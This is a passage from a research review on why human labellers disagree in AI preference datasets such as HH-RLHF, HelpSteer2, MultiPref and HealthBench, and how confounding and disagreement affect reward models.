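At ρ = 1, none of the models did much better than guessing, although each had the correct objective as an input. The multihead model's harmlessness head, for example, had never trained on a helpfulness prompt. The more elaborate designs scored slightly below the base model.

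Once the training data included mismatched examples, every model improved and their ranking reversed. The base model gained 5.1 percentage points and the adversarial model gained 10.2. Separating the objective from the prompt seems to help only when the data contain some examples where the two don't match. Even then, the best model was wrong on more than a third of the examples that broke the link between objective and prompt.

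Most real datasets would be harder to learn from. They rarely record the labeller's true objective, and without it a developer can't tell which examples break the link. This experiment also had only two objectives, whereas real contexts such as expertise come in degrees and combine with one another. As the number of contexts grows, a dataset needs more labels to cover every combination of context and prompt.

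Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose changing how developers collect data. Developers could assign prompts to labellers at random, ask labellers for their reasons, or gather data about the labellers and their circumstances.

### Assigning prompts at random

Randomly assigning prompts to labellers deals with confounding most directly, because neither a labeller's expertise nor any unrecorded characteristic can then influence which prompts they judge. With enough labels, it also creates overlap, because laypeople will judge some niche questions and experts will judge some everyday ones.

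However, a layperson may be unable to tell which of two answers to a niche medical question is correct. Letting labellers skip questions they can't judge, as OpenAI did, would partly restore the link, because laypeople would skip the niche ones. Labellers would also go back to guessing what somebody else wanted from the prompt. A developer who wants to compare labellers on the same prompt also has to pay for several labels instead of one.

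*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that partly follows this design, with about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. Labellers judged answers both to prompts the researchers had chosen in advance and to their own. At least 10 people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one labeller per prompt. But the shared prompts only open conversations, and labellers wrote every later prompt themselves, so the link can return from the second turn onwards.

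Sharing prompts also helps little if the candidate answers are too alike. In an experiment on PRISM prompts, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* had a language model pick the answer that better matched a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones. Fine-tuning on these choices barely shifted the model towards the chosen values when the candidates were independent samples from one model, but when the researchers prompted the model to produce different candidates, fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of comparisons with the original.

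*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) extends the intervention on answers by using a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute. These pairs can help show which feature of an answer caused a preference, but they don't remove the link between labeller and prompt.

Developers also have a good reason to keep collecting self-written prompts, because they show what people actually ask. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects the public's own prompts and votes on a large scale. Its creators released the data openly, partly so that other researchers could try to separate out the biases.

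### Asking labellers for their reasons

A stated reason could distinguish between explanations that the labeller's choices alone can't separate. For example, "I'm a cardiologist and need the exact figures" suggests the preference comes from the labeller's expertise, while "this is a technical question" suggests it comes from the prompt.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested stated reasons in simulated robot tasks. A robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the preferred attempt was always the one that did so. In the training data, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick up a cube and always blue when the task was to place one. The researchers then swapped the colours, so a reward model relying on colour would choose the wrong cube.

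Each comparison came with a stated reason, which was that the cube was larger. A language model converted this sentence into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's movements. The method splits each movement's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. The reward model is trained to explain the preference using the first part and to give both movements the same score for the remainder. This makes it harder for the model to attribute the choice to colour.

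| Training for the picking task | Accuracy after the colour swap |
|---|---|
| Picking task only, no reasons | 54% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% |
| Both tasks, reasons as an extra training signal | 62% |
| Both tasks, reasons used to split the representation | 82% |

Pooling the two tasks gave the reward model examples of large cubes in both colours, but raised accuracy only from 54% to 60%. Adding the reasons as an extra training signal hardly helped either. Most of the improvement came from using the reason to limit what could explain the preference. With this method, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason.

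The reasons in this experiment were synthetic and always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from real labellers may be noisy or costly to obtain. In Community Alignment, labellers explained their choices in 44% of comparisons, and the researchers had people audit the explanations.

Paying for explanations doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People didn't notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Ordinary labelling doesn't swap answers, so 91% isn't an estimate of how often stated reasons are false. But people can evidently write a plausible reason for a choice they never made, and a developer would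 struggle to identify such reasons by reading them.

Machine-written reasons are much cheaper. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) added them to existing datasets and found that models learned from fewer comparisons and became less prone to long-winded answers. They are less promising for fixing confounding, because a language model writes them from only the prompt, the answers and the label, which don't show whether the labeller preferred jargon because they were a doctor.

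### Adjusting for recorded context

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to correct for confounding without collecting new labels. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In HH-RLHF, they treat the helpfulness or harmlessness instruction as the confounder. Their correction is the same weighted average as in the medical example:

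P(A preferred to B, if assigned x) = Σ P(A preferred to B | x, c) × P(c), adding up over every context c

Le and colleagues derive this formula assuming that the data record every confounder. The formula also needs overlap, because it uses the preference for each prompt under each context, but HH-RLHF has almost no labels for helpfulness prompts judged on harm. Their algorithm fills the gap by attaching each instruction to the prompt in turn and keeping the recorded winner. In effect, this trains the model to prefer the same answer under both instructions, although labellers given the other instruction might well have chosen differently.

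The method raised accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons by between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points over ordinary DPO, across three small language models. Accuracy rose more, by 3.1 to 5.9 points, on a dataset of Reddit posts where the confounder was the community where people wrote and voted. These were ordinary held-out comparisons, so the gains don't show how the method would perform on examples that break the link. The effect on the models' own answers was mixed. When a language model judged them against HH-RLHF's preferred answers, the largest model's win rate fell from 58.2% to 57.5%. Adjusting for both instructions doubles the computation on HH-RLHF, and using all 18 communities in the Reddit data would multiply it by 18.

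In theory, a developer might need less information. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the factors behind intended preferences can be recovered from data even when the data contain no proxy for the spurious factors. The proof assumes that text arises from a set of spurious factors and a set of genuine ones. That division suits a bias such as favouring long answers, but jargon is harder to classify because it is a drawback for a layperson and may be what an expert wants.

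Averaging over contexts has a similar limitation. Even with perfect data, the adjusted preference for jargon in the medical example would be 55%, which describes neither experts nor laypeople. A developer who wants to serve both groups would need to keep the context as an input to the reward model, and would still need labels from laypeople on niche questions.

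## Why labellers split in two preference datasets

Differences between labellers are easiest to study when several people have judged the same comparison. Dataset builders, however, have often collected extra votes to get rid of disagreement. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged as a myth the traditional view that each item has one correct label, that anyone who chooses a different one has made an error, and that a good dataset is one whose labellers agree. They argued that disagreement also carries information about the item and the guidelines labellers follow.

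### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty's labellers read medical sentences and chose the relation that each sentence expressed between two marked terms, for example that a drug treats a disease. They all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence about how DDT was used against typhus-carrying insects in the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. How much labellers disagree therefore indicates how clearly a sentence expresses the relation.

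The list of possible labels can also cause disagreement. Another sentence linked a group of drugs to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some labellers called the disease a side effect and others said the drugs caused it. Most experts also couldn't tell from the sentence which label applied.

Dataset builders usually respond to such cases by adding rules to the guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that this raised agreement without improving quality, because it pushed labellers to give answers they might not believe. One set of guidelines told labellers to assume that geographic relations never change. When a sentence said that Monica Lewinsky had gone elsewhere to get away from the US capital, they had to record her as located in the capital.

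Some disagreement does come from careless work. Aroyo and Welty classed labellers as low-quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other labeller. A minority who share an unusual reading would not be classed as low-quality. A follow-up, *Empirical methodology for crowdsourcing ground truth*, compared their approach with majority voting on four tasks, including identifying events in tweets and interpreting sounds, and concluded that measuring disagreement is essential for getting high-quality labels.

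Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that the field still treats disagreement as technical noise. They call the result a "consensus trap". Preferences should leave more room for legitimate disagreement than medical sentences do, because two people can understand a prompt the same way and still want different answers.

### How the builders of HelpSteer2 filtered their labels

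HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), shows how much disagreement a builder can remove. About 1,000 people in the United States rated pairs of answers, mostly to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online. They rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, such as correctness and length. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

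The builders kept only the three sets of ratings that agreed most. Their contractor removed the work of labellers who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the builders dropped the prompts where helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which eliminated about 10% of the samples. All the filters together removed about half of the ratings.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.791 in the final dataset. Part of this increase came from keeping only the closest three of five ratings, which raises agreement whatever the reason for the disagreement. Clearer guidelines, which covered how to rate helpfulness when the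 prompt was unclear, may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues knew that some differences came from personal preference and not from misunderstanding, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise.

This kind of filtering may help in practice. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, while the same language model trained on HH-RLHF did so 73.9% of the time, despite having far more data. HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and more detailed ratings, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed. RewardBench also designates one answer in each pair as the better one, so it can't measure what a reward model loses when its builders discard dissenting votes.

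*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports similar benefits from clear, verified labels for another family of reward models. But even its trained labellers kept finding pairs they couldn't confidently decide, because the better answer depended on the context or on what the reader expected. The researchers questioned whether a single reward model could represent such varied preferences.

### How often labellers split

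MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, has four votes on each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 comparisons, each with two votes from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Labellers either declared a tie or chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly or significantly better.

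For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with the creators of both datasets to release the individual labels, including ratings that HelpSteer2's creators had filtered out for high disagreement. They call a preference diverging if labellers chose different answers and at least one labeller had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's labellers had rated answers instead of choosing between them, so the researchers subtracted one answer's rating from the other's. They counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

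By this definition, labellers' preferences diverged in about 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Weighted kappa for the preferences was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

The lower share of splits in HelpSteer2 doesn't mean its labellers were more alike, because more votes create more chances for somebody to dissent. If every labeller independently chose answer A 90% of the time, four labellers would split on 34% of comparisons and three would split on 27%.

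Rating and comparing are also different tasks. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students do both with the same 720 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with two students assigned to each comparison. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one task did so in the other. Each student did each task only once, so some of this difference may reflect inconsistency rather than the change of task. Still, it would be a mistake to treat divisiveness as a fixed property of a pair of answers.

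Counting splits also can't show whether disagreement is error. In the example with four labellers, 34% of comparisons would split whether the 10% who chose B had a good reason or clicked the wrong button. Somebody has to read the comparisons to find out why labellers split.

### Ten reasons for a split

Zhang and colleagues read 100 split comparisons from each dataset and sorted the apparent reasons into ten categories. Three of them then coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset to check whether they agreed. One comparison could have several reasons, so the percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset. The researchers group the categories into underspecified prompts, style, refusals and errors. The last column of the table below regroups them by whether the disagreement seems to come from missing context about the user, from the labeller's taste or from error.

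| Apparent reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Missing context |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Mostly missing context |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Taste or missing context |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Taste or missing context |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Values or missing context |
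| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% | Error or missing context |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Values or missing context |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Taste or values |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | Expertise or error |

The coders agreed moderately well. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of reasons as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. That is enough agreement to trust the broad pattern, such as the prominence of length, but not to read much into a difference between 10% and 14% in samples this small.

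### Missing context, taste and error

Underspecified prompts are the clearest cases of missing context. One user asked an AI system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The first answer described itself as robust and scalable, while the second displayed a command prompt and waited for input. One more sentence in the prompt could flip the preference, because a user writing a children's play might want the first answer and a user practising database commands would want the second.

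Labellers also split over how technical an answer should be. In one example, a user who had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asked for an explanation, and the two answers assumed different amounts of physics. Labellers would have had less to disagree about if they had known the user's education.

Taste is a better explanation for why labellers split over a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both answers fit the request, and more information about the task wouldn't help a labeller decide which verse was funnier. The most a developer could find out is whose sense of humour the chatbot should suit.

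Length, the most common reason in both datasets, is much harder to classify. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. A labeller who chose the short one may always like short answers, or may have pictured someone standing in a shop. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, labellers had to rate length relative to what the user would expect, which they had to guess. Because length appears in so many splits, we can't calculate from the table how much disagreement comes from missing context and how much from taste. Giving the same labellers a description of the user would help separate the two, since it should shrink only the splits caused by missing context.

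Splits over refusals are also hard to classify. When one MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. Labellers may have split because they held different values, imagined different users or understood their instructions differently. A written policy on such requests could make the labels consistent without changing anyone's opinion. The HelpSteer2 sample had no splits over safety, probably because its prompts came mostly from ordinary conversations, while MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

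The error category covers mistakes in the AI system's answers, not mistakes by labellers. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in algebra. One answer named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither finds a generator by itself. Labellers who didn't know this may have chosen the answer that read better, while those who did may have disagreed about which mistake was worse. The split would then come from differences in expertise or priorities, both of which are hidden context.

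The figures of 14% and 24% therefore don't measure how often labellers make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons from the text instead of asking the labellers, and the text doesn't show whether someone clicked the wrong answer. A coder looking for a reason would usually find one anyway, since most pairs of answers differ in length or layout. Zhang and colleagues also coded only split comparisons, so we can't check whether differences in length are less common when labellers agree.

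The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than error, and that factors such as length, technical level and how labellers interpreted the prompt influenced more than 75% of the splits. Their examples show that most splits have a reasonable explanation other than a mistake, but it is less certain how often that explanation is the true one. It would help to know how often the same labeller gives a different answer when shown the same comparison again.

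### What reward models learn from split votes

Developers who have several votes on a comparison often keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–1 vote looks the same as a 4–0 vote. If they instead use each vote as a separate training example, a 3–1 vote trains the model to predict a 75% preference for the majority's choice.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. For each test comparison, they recorded the predicted probability that people would prefer the answer with the higher score, so the lowest possible value was 0.5. The averages for the Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref were as follows:

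| Test comparisons | Number | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| The majority declared a tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Labellers split | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Labellers split, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The model trained on majority labels was about as confident when labellers had split (0.798) as when they had agreed (0.786). It was most confident when labellers had strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every vote made the model less confident on all types of comparison, but its confidence was still similar whether labellers had split or agreed. Both models were less confident about ties, so they had learned to recognise some pairs of answers that labellers found equally good.

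A prediction of 0.798 is defensible for a comparison that split 3–1, but comparisons without any dissent received nearly the same prediction. Training a chatbot with these scores would push it towards one side of a dispute about as firmly as towards an answer that everybody liked.

The results on HelpSteer2 were slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels averaged 0.722 on split comparisons and 0.751 on agreed ones. A reward model that predicts the ratings directly also gave split comparisons a smaller average score gap than agreed ones (0.706 against 0.811 points). But the gap grew to 0.834 points when labellers had significant preferences for opposite responses.

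The Bradley–Terry formula allows a reward model to give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide people, so it doesn't force this outcome. The models may have seen too few examples to learn which differences are divisive.

Zhang and colleagues then tried predicting a distribution of scores. They adapted the mean-and-variance model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had tested on relabelled HH-RLHF data, and made two main changes. First, their version uses the strength of each preference. If a random draw from A's distribution is within 0.5 of a draw from B's, the model counts it as a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the predicted shares of these labels close to the shares of actual votes. Second, the model no longer treats the two scores as independent during training.

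The researchers measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher. To test how well each model detected splits, they also measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen comparison with significant disagreement as more divisive than a randomly chosen one with high agreement. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref split detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 split detection |
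|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Original mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 54.9% | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Adapted mean-and-variance | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 64.8% |

Training on all votes did not help by itself. Predicting a spread improved split detection by up to about 16 percentage points, and the adapted model did this without losing accuracy. The original version was hardly better than chance at picking the preferred answer in MultiPref, so its success on artificially mixed labels didn't carry over to real votes.

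A detection score of 61.5% is too low for a developer to rely on the model's prediction for any one comparison, but the model could help a developer choose which comparisons to examine more closely. Zhang and colleagues tried this with WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Among the 50 prompts that their rating model ranked most divisive, they found 21 that caused disagreement over whether to refuse and 8 that were underspecified. On the underspecified prompts, the benchmark's AI judge usually gave lower scores to answers that asked the user for clarification.

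Later papers, including *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), also train on vote shares from both datasets. In their experiments with anchor labels, Fang and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for either side and discarded comparisons that came out even. This removes pairs that everyone found equally good, but it also removes 2–2 splits, in which people disagreed the most. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a related concern, that a method designed to respect diversity can still select one of several acceptable answers as its target.

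Other researchers still treat dissent as a sign of unreliability. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that estimates a separate reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 labellers. Language models trained this way did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. This is good evidence that the method produces answers the judge prefers, but weaker evidence that the labellers with low estimates were careless, because someone with unusual but consistent tastes could also get a low estimate.

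### Experts and crowdworkers

The MultiPref dataset records whether each labeller was an expert, but its paper assumed that labellers within each group didn't vary and left the question to later work. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this assumption and found that the two experts assigned to a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, including cases in which only one of them declared a tie.

Each comparison had only two experts and two crowdworkers, so any rule for settling a split within a group would affect the result. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these comparisons, counting ties, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons.

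Jha calls 9.2% a floor because comparisons on which each group agrees internally are probably easier than the rest. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the two groups chose opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of cases, depending on the rule for breaking ties. The 2.5% figure comes from counting every disagreement within a group as a tie, which leaves the same 265 or so reversals divided by a larger total.

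Some of these reversals could occur even if experts and crowdworkers had identical preferences. Suppose everyone independently chooses A 80% of the time. Two people will then agree 68% of the time, and when both pairs agree internally, they will choose opposite winners in about 11% of cases:

(2 × 0.8² × 0.2²) / 0.68² ≈ 0.11

The 11% in this example is already more than the 9.2% that Jha found. Real comparisons vary in how evenly they divide people, so 11% isn't a forecast for MultiPref. But the example shows that two votes per group are too few to attribute a reversal to expertise. Comparing randomly formed pairs of labellers would provide a better baseline, but Jha doesn't report that comparison.

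Some evidence suggests that crowdworkers and experts differ systematically. Jha had three AI judges label a sample of MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges' preferences may be closer to the crowdworkers', but less consistent labels from the experts could produce the same result.

Jha also found evidence against the idea that people disagree mainly when two answers are close in quality. The two groups' majority labels differed in 48.1% of comparisons between the most closely matched AI models and in 51.4% of comparisons between the most unequal ones. This is only an indirect test, because a strong model can give a poor answer.

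### Why a stable ranking can mislead

MultiPref's answers came from six AI models. Jha ranked the models by how often they won, and the order was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers'. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons, but these disagreements didn't change the ranking of the dataset's six models.

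A ranking averages over many comparisons, so reversals in a model's favour cancel out reversals against it. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and most of the models were far enough apart to keep their places. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping. If ten models were spread over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would change places would rise to 86%, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain.

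Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so disagreements that cancel out in an overall ranking may not cancel out in training. Suppose experts prefer one model's answers to medical questions and another's to cooking questions, while crowdworkers prefer the reverse. If the two kinds of question are equally common, both groups will rank the models as equal. But reward models trained on the two groups' labels will favour opposite answers to each kind of question. Random reversals are less harmful, because a reward model pools similar comparisons to some extent and can average the reversals out. Jha tested only AI judges and presents the effect on reward models as a conjecture.

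Few other datasets would allow such a test. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a survey of research on variation between labellers, notes that the makers of major language models virtually stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds after 2022. It calls on dataset builders to release individual votes, as HelpSteer2's builders eventually did.

### Whether the experts are right

A gap between experts' and crowdworkers' labels is not enough reason to use only the experts' labels, because the gap alone doesn't show which group is right, or whether there is a right answer. If two experts disagree on half of the comparisons, there is often no single expert view to adopt. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary labellers' scores matched those of domain experts about 70% of the time. That looks respectable rather than low if the experts often disagree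 among themselves.

Experts' knowledge can also cause them to label incorrectly. In the study of medical sentences, crowdworkers were 81% accurate overall and medical experts 79%. The experts did better on some relations, such as the one between a test and the disease it diagnoses, where they were 89% accurate and the crowdworkers 72%. But the experts tended to report relations they knew to be true, even when the sentence didn't express them. One sentence said only that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts recorded that haemophilia causes the joint disease, while the crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and recorded no relation.

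Experts have a clearer advantage when an answer contains a checkable mistake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions and include different kinds of errors. They recruited 377 crowdworkers and 20 experts, whom they defined as people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They used the labellers' choices to calculate Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale.

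Among answers of about 100 words, correct ones got an Elo rating of 1091 from crowdworkers, and those with several major factual errors got 1025. These ratings imply that crowdworkers would prefer the correct answer 59% of the time. The experts' ratings were 1162 and 892, which imply 83%. The experts' labels were better here, and because the errors were planted, we have a reason to think so that doesn't depend on the experts' authority.

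Even so, the experts rated a long answer with one minor factual error (1137) above a short answer with none (1029). They may have missed the error or reasonably preferred more detail, and the ratings don't show which. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so small differences between their ratings are uncertain.

In the drug-dose example, a pharmacist would be more likely than a parent to notice a wrong dose in either answer. But if both answers give the correct dose, the pharmacist's preference for the bare figure mainly reflects what is useful to a pharmacist.

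## Physicians grading health answers with missing information

In MultiPref, anyone with a graduate degree in the relevant field counted as an expert. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well AI systems handle health questions, used only physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. If labellers disagreed mainly because some knew too little, these physicians should rarely disagree.

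### Grades instead of comparisons

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation, an AI system's answer and a criterion, and recorded whether the answer met the criterion, rather than choosing between two answers. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If they had graded at random with the same pass rate, two physicians would have disagreed on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

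Hidden context can change a grade much as it can flip a preference. Suppose a parent writes that their child has a fever, the AI system recommends rest and fluids, and physicians grade whether the answer suggests the right level of care. A physician who pictures a five-year-old may mark this criterion as met, while one who pictures a newborn, for whom a fever can be an emergency, will mark it as not met. But a grade on one criterion doesn't show which of two answers a physician would prefer, because an answer can fail that criterion and still be better overall.

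### Where the variation comes from

HealthBench's creators attributed the splits to many causes, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in physicians' specialties and tolerance for risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much some of these causes matter. They counted each grade as 1 if the criterion was met and 0 if it wasn't, and modelled it as a sum:

grade = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

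They then divided the variance of the grades among the last three terms.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A typical physician's pass rate differed from the average by about 7 percentage points (the square root of the physician variance), and a typical criterion's by 17. Leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

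Physicians may still differ in ways that the physician term misses, because it captures only consistent leniency. A physician who was strict about children's symptoms and relaxed about adults' could come out as average, and that difference would end up in the remainder.

The remainder also includes real differences between answers, since one answer may plainly meet a criterion that another plainly fails. We can roughly separate these differences from disagreement between physicians. If an answer has a probability p of passing, two physicians will split with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a single grade is half of that. A split rate of 22.5% therefore implies a variance of about 0.11 within cases, or roughly 60% of the total. The other 20 percentage points or so of the remainder come from differences between answers that physicians agreed on.

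Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled whether physicians would split. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. The question's medical specialty helped little, and a model given the full text of each case predicted splits no better than chance.

### Missing information and unsettled medicine

The clearest pattern came from tags describing the uncertainty in each of 711 prompts, which physicians had agreed on in a separate exercise. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which the user could clear up. Irreducible uncertainty means medical knowledge itself is unsettled.

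| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. The split rate was 28.0% for prompts with reducible uncertainty and 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. The odds of a split were therefore about 0.389 (28.0/72.0) and 0.152 (13.2/86.8), which gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. A split was only about 2.1 times as likely with reducible uncertainty, because that comparison uses the percentages themselves (28.0/13.2).

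An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so medical uncertainty by itself seems to have had little effect. The interval around that estimate, 0.82 to 1.25, allows for a modest effect in either direction.

Physicians may have agreed so often when the medicine was unsettled because they all knew the evidence was weak and could agree that a good answer should include that caveat. But when the prompt left out the child's age, each physician had to make their own assumption about it.

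A second set of tags, covering 3,230 cases, recorded whether the prompt gave enough context. Physicians split on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with it, an odds ratio of 1.56. This supports the main finding, but missing context doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

### How much missing information explains

The three uncertainty categories account for only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. This figure is a pseudo-R², which measures how much the categories improve on predicting the same chance of disagreement for every case. It is low partly because the categories describe whole prompts, while physicians graded individual answers against specific criteria. For example, a missing age might matter for a criterion about urgency but not for one about clear writing.

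The small number of graders also limits the figure. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, and two physicians will agree half the time on a case that divides the profession evenly. So a perfect measure of how divisive each case was would still fail to predict many individual disagreements.

Physicians split on about 19% of the 8,526 tagged cases. If they had split on cases with reducible uncertainty only as often as on those with no uncertainty, the overall rate would have been about 13%, with roughly three in ten fewer splits. That would be a worthwhile improvement for a developer, though most of the disagreement would remain.

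Even this estimate assumes that missing information caused the whole difference. Nobody added the missing details to the prompts and had physicians grade the answers again. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criterion, and some criteria may be harder to apply than others. Physicians disagreed most often (30.0%) in the part of HealthBench about seeking context, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether an answer asked for enough context.

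The evidence on specialty is weaker. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed about as often inside their own specialty as outside it, but the data didn't identify anyone's specialty. They had a language model assign a specialty to each question, then assumed each physician's specialty was the one they had graded most often. On average, only 42% of a physician's grades came from that specialty, so a cardiologist could easily have been counted as a family doctor. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the unexplained disagreement may come from physicians who would have graded the same case differently a second time.

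### Disagreements that discussion resolves

Experts can also disagree when they all have the same information. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examines which of these disagreements remain after adjudication, in which labellers who disagree review the case again and consider each other's arguments.

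Thirty-six sleep technologists, who are trained specialists but not physicians, worked in 12 panels of three. Each panel scored one patient's overnight recording of brain waves and other signals. The technologists first worked alone, assigning every 30-second window to one of five stages, such as waking or REM sleep.

Panel members then took turns reviewing the windows they had disagreed on. Each member saw the others' classifications and reasons, classified the window again, and had to cite at least one rule from the scoring guidelines. They marked how far the recording met each condition of the rule and could add a comment. The software hid everyone's name and background because, in trial sessions, the most dominant or apparently most expert people had sometimes swayed the group.

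The technologists initially disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows, or 44%. After three rounds, 1,667 remained unresolved, and full agreement had risen from 56% to 84% of all windows. The estimated share of sleep spent in REM also fell significantly, which could affect a patient's treatment.

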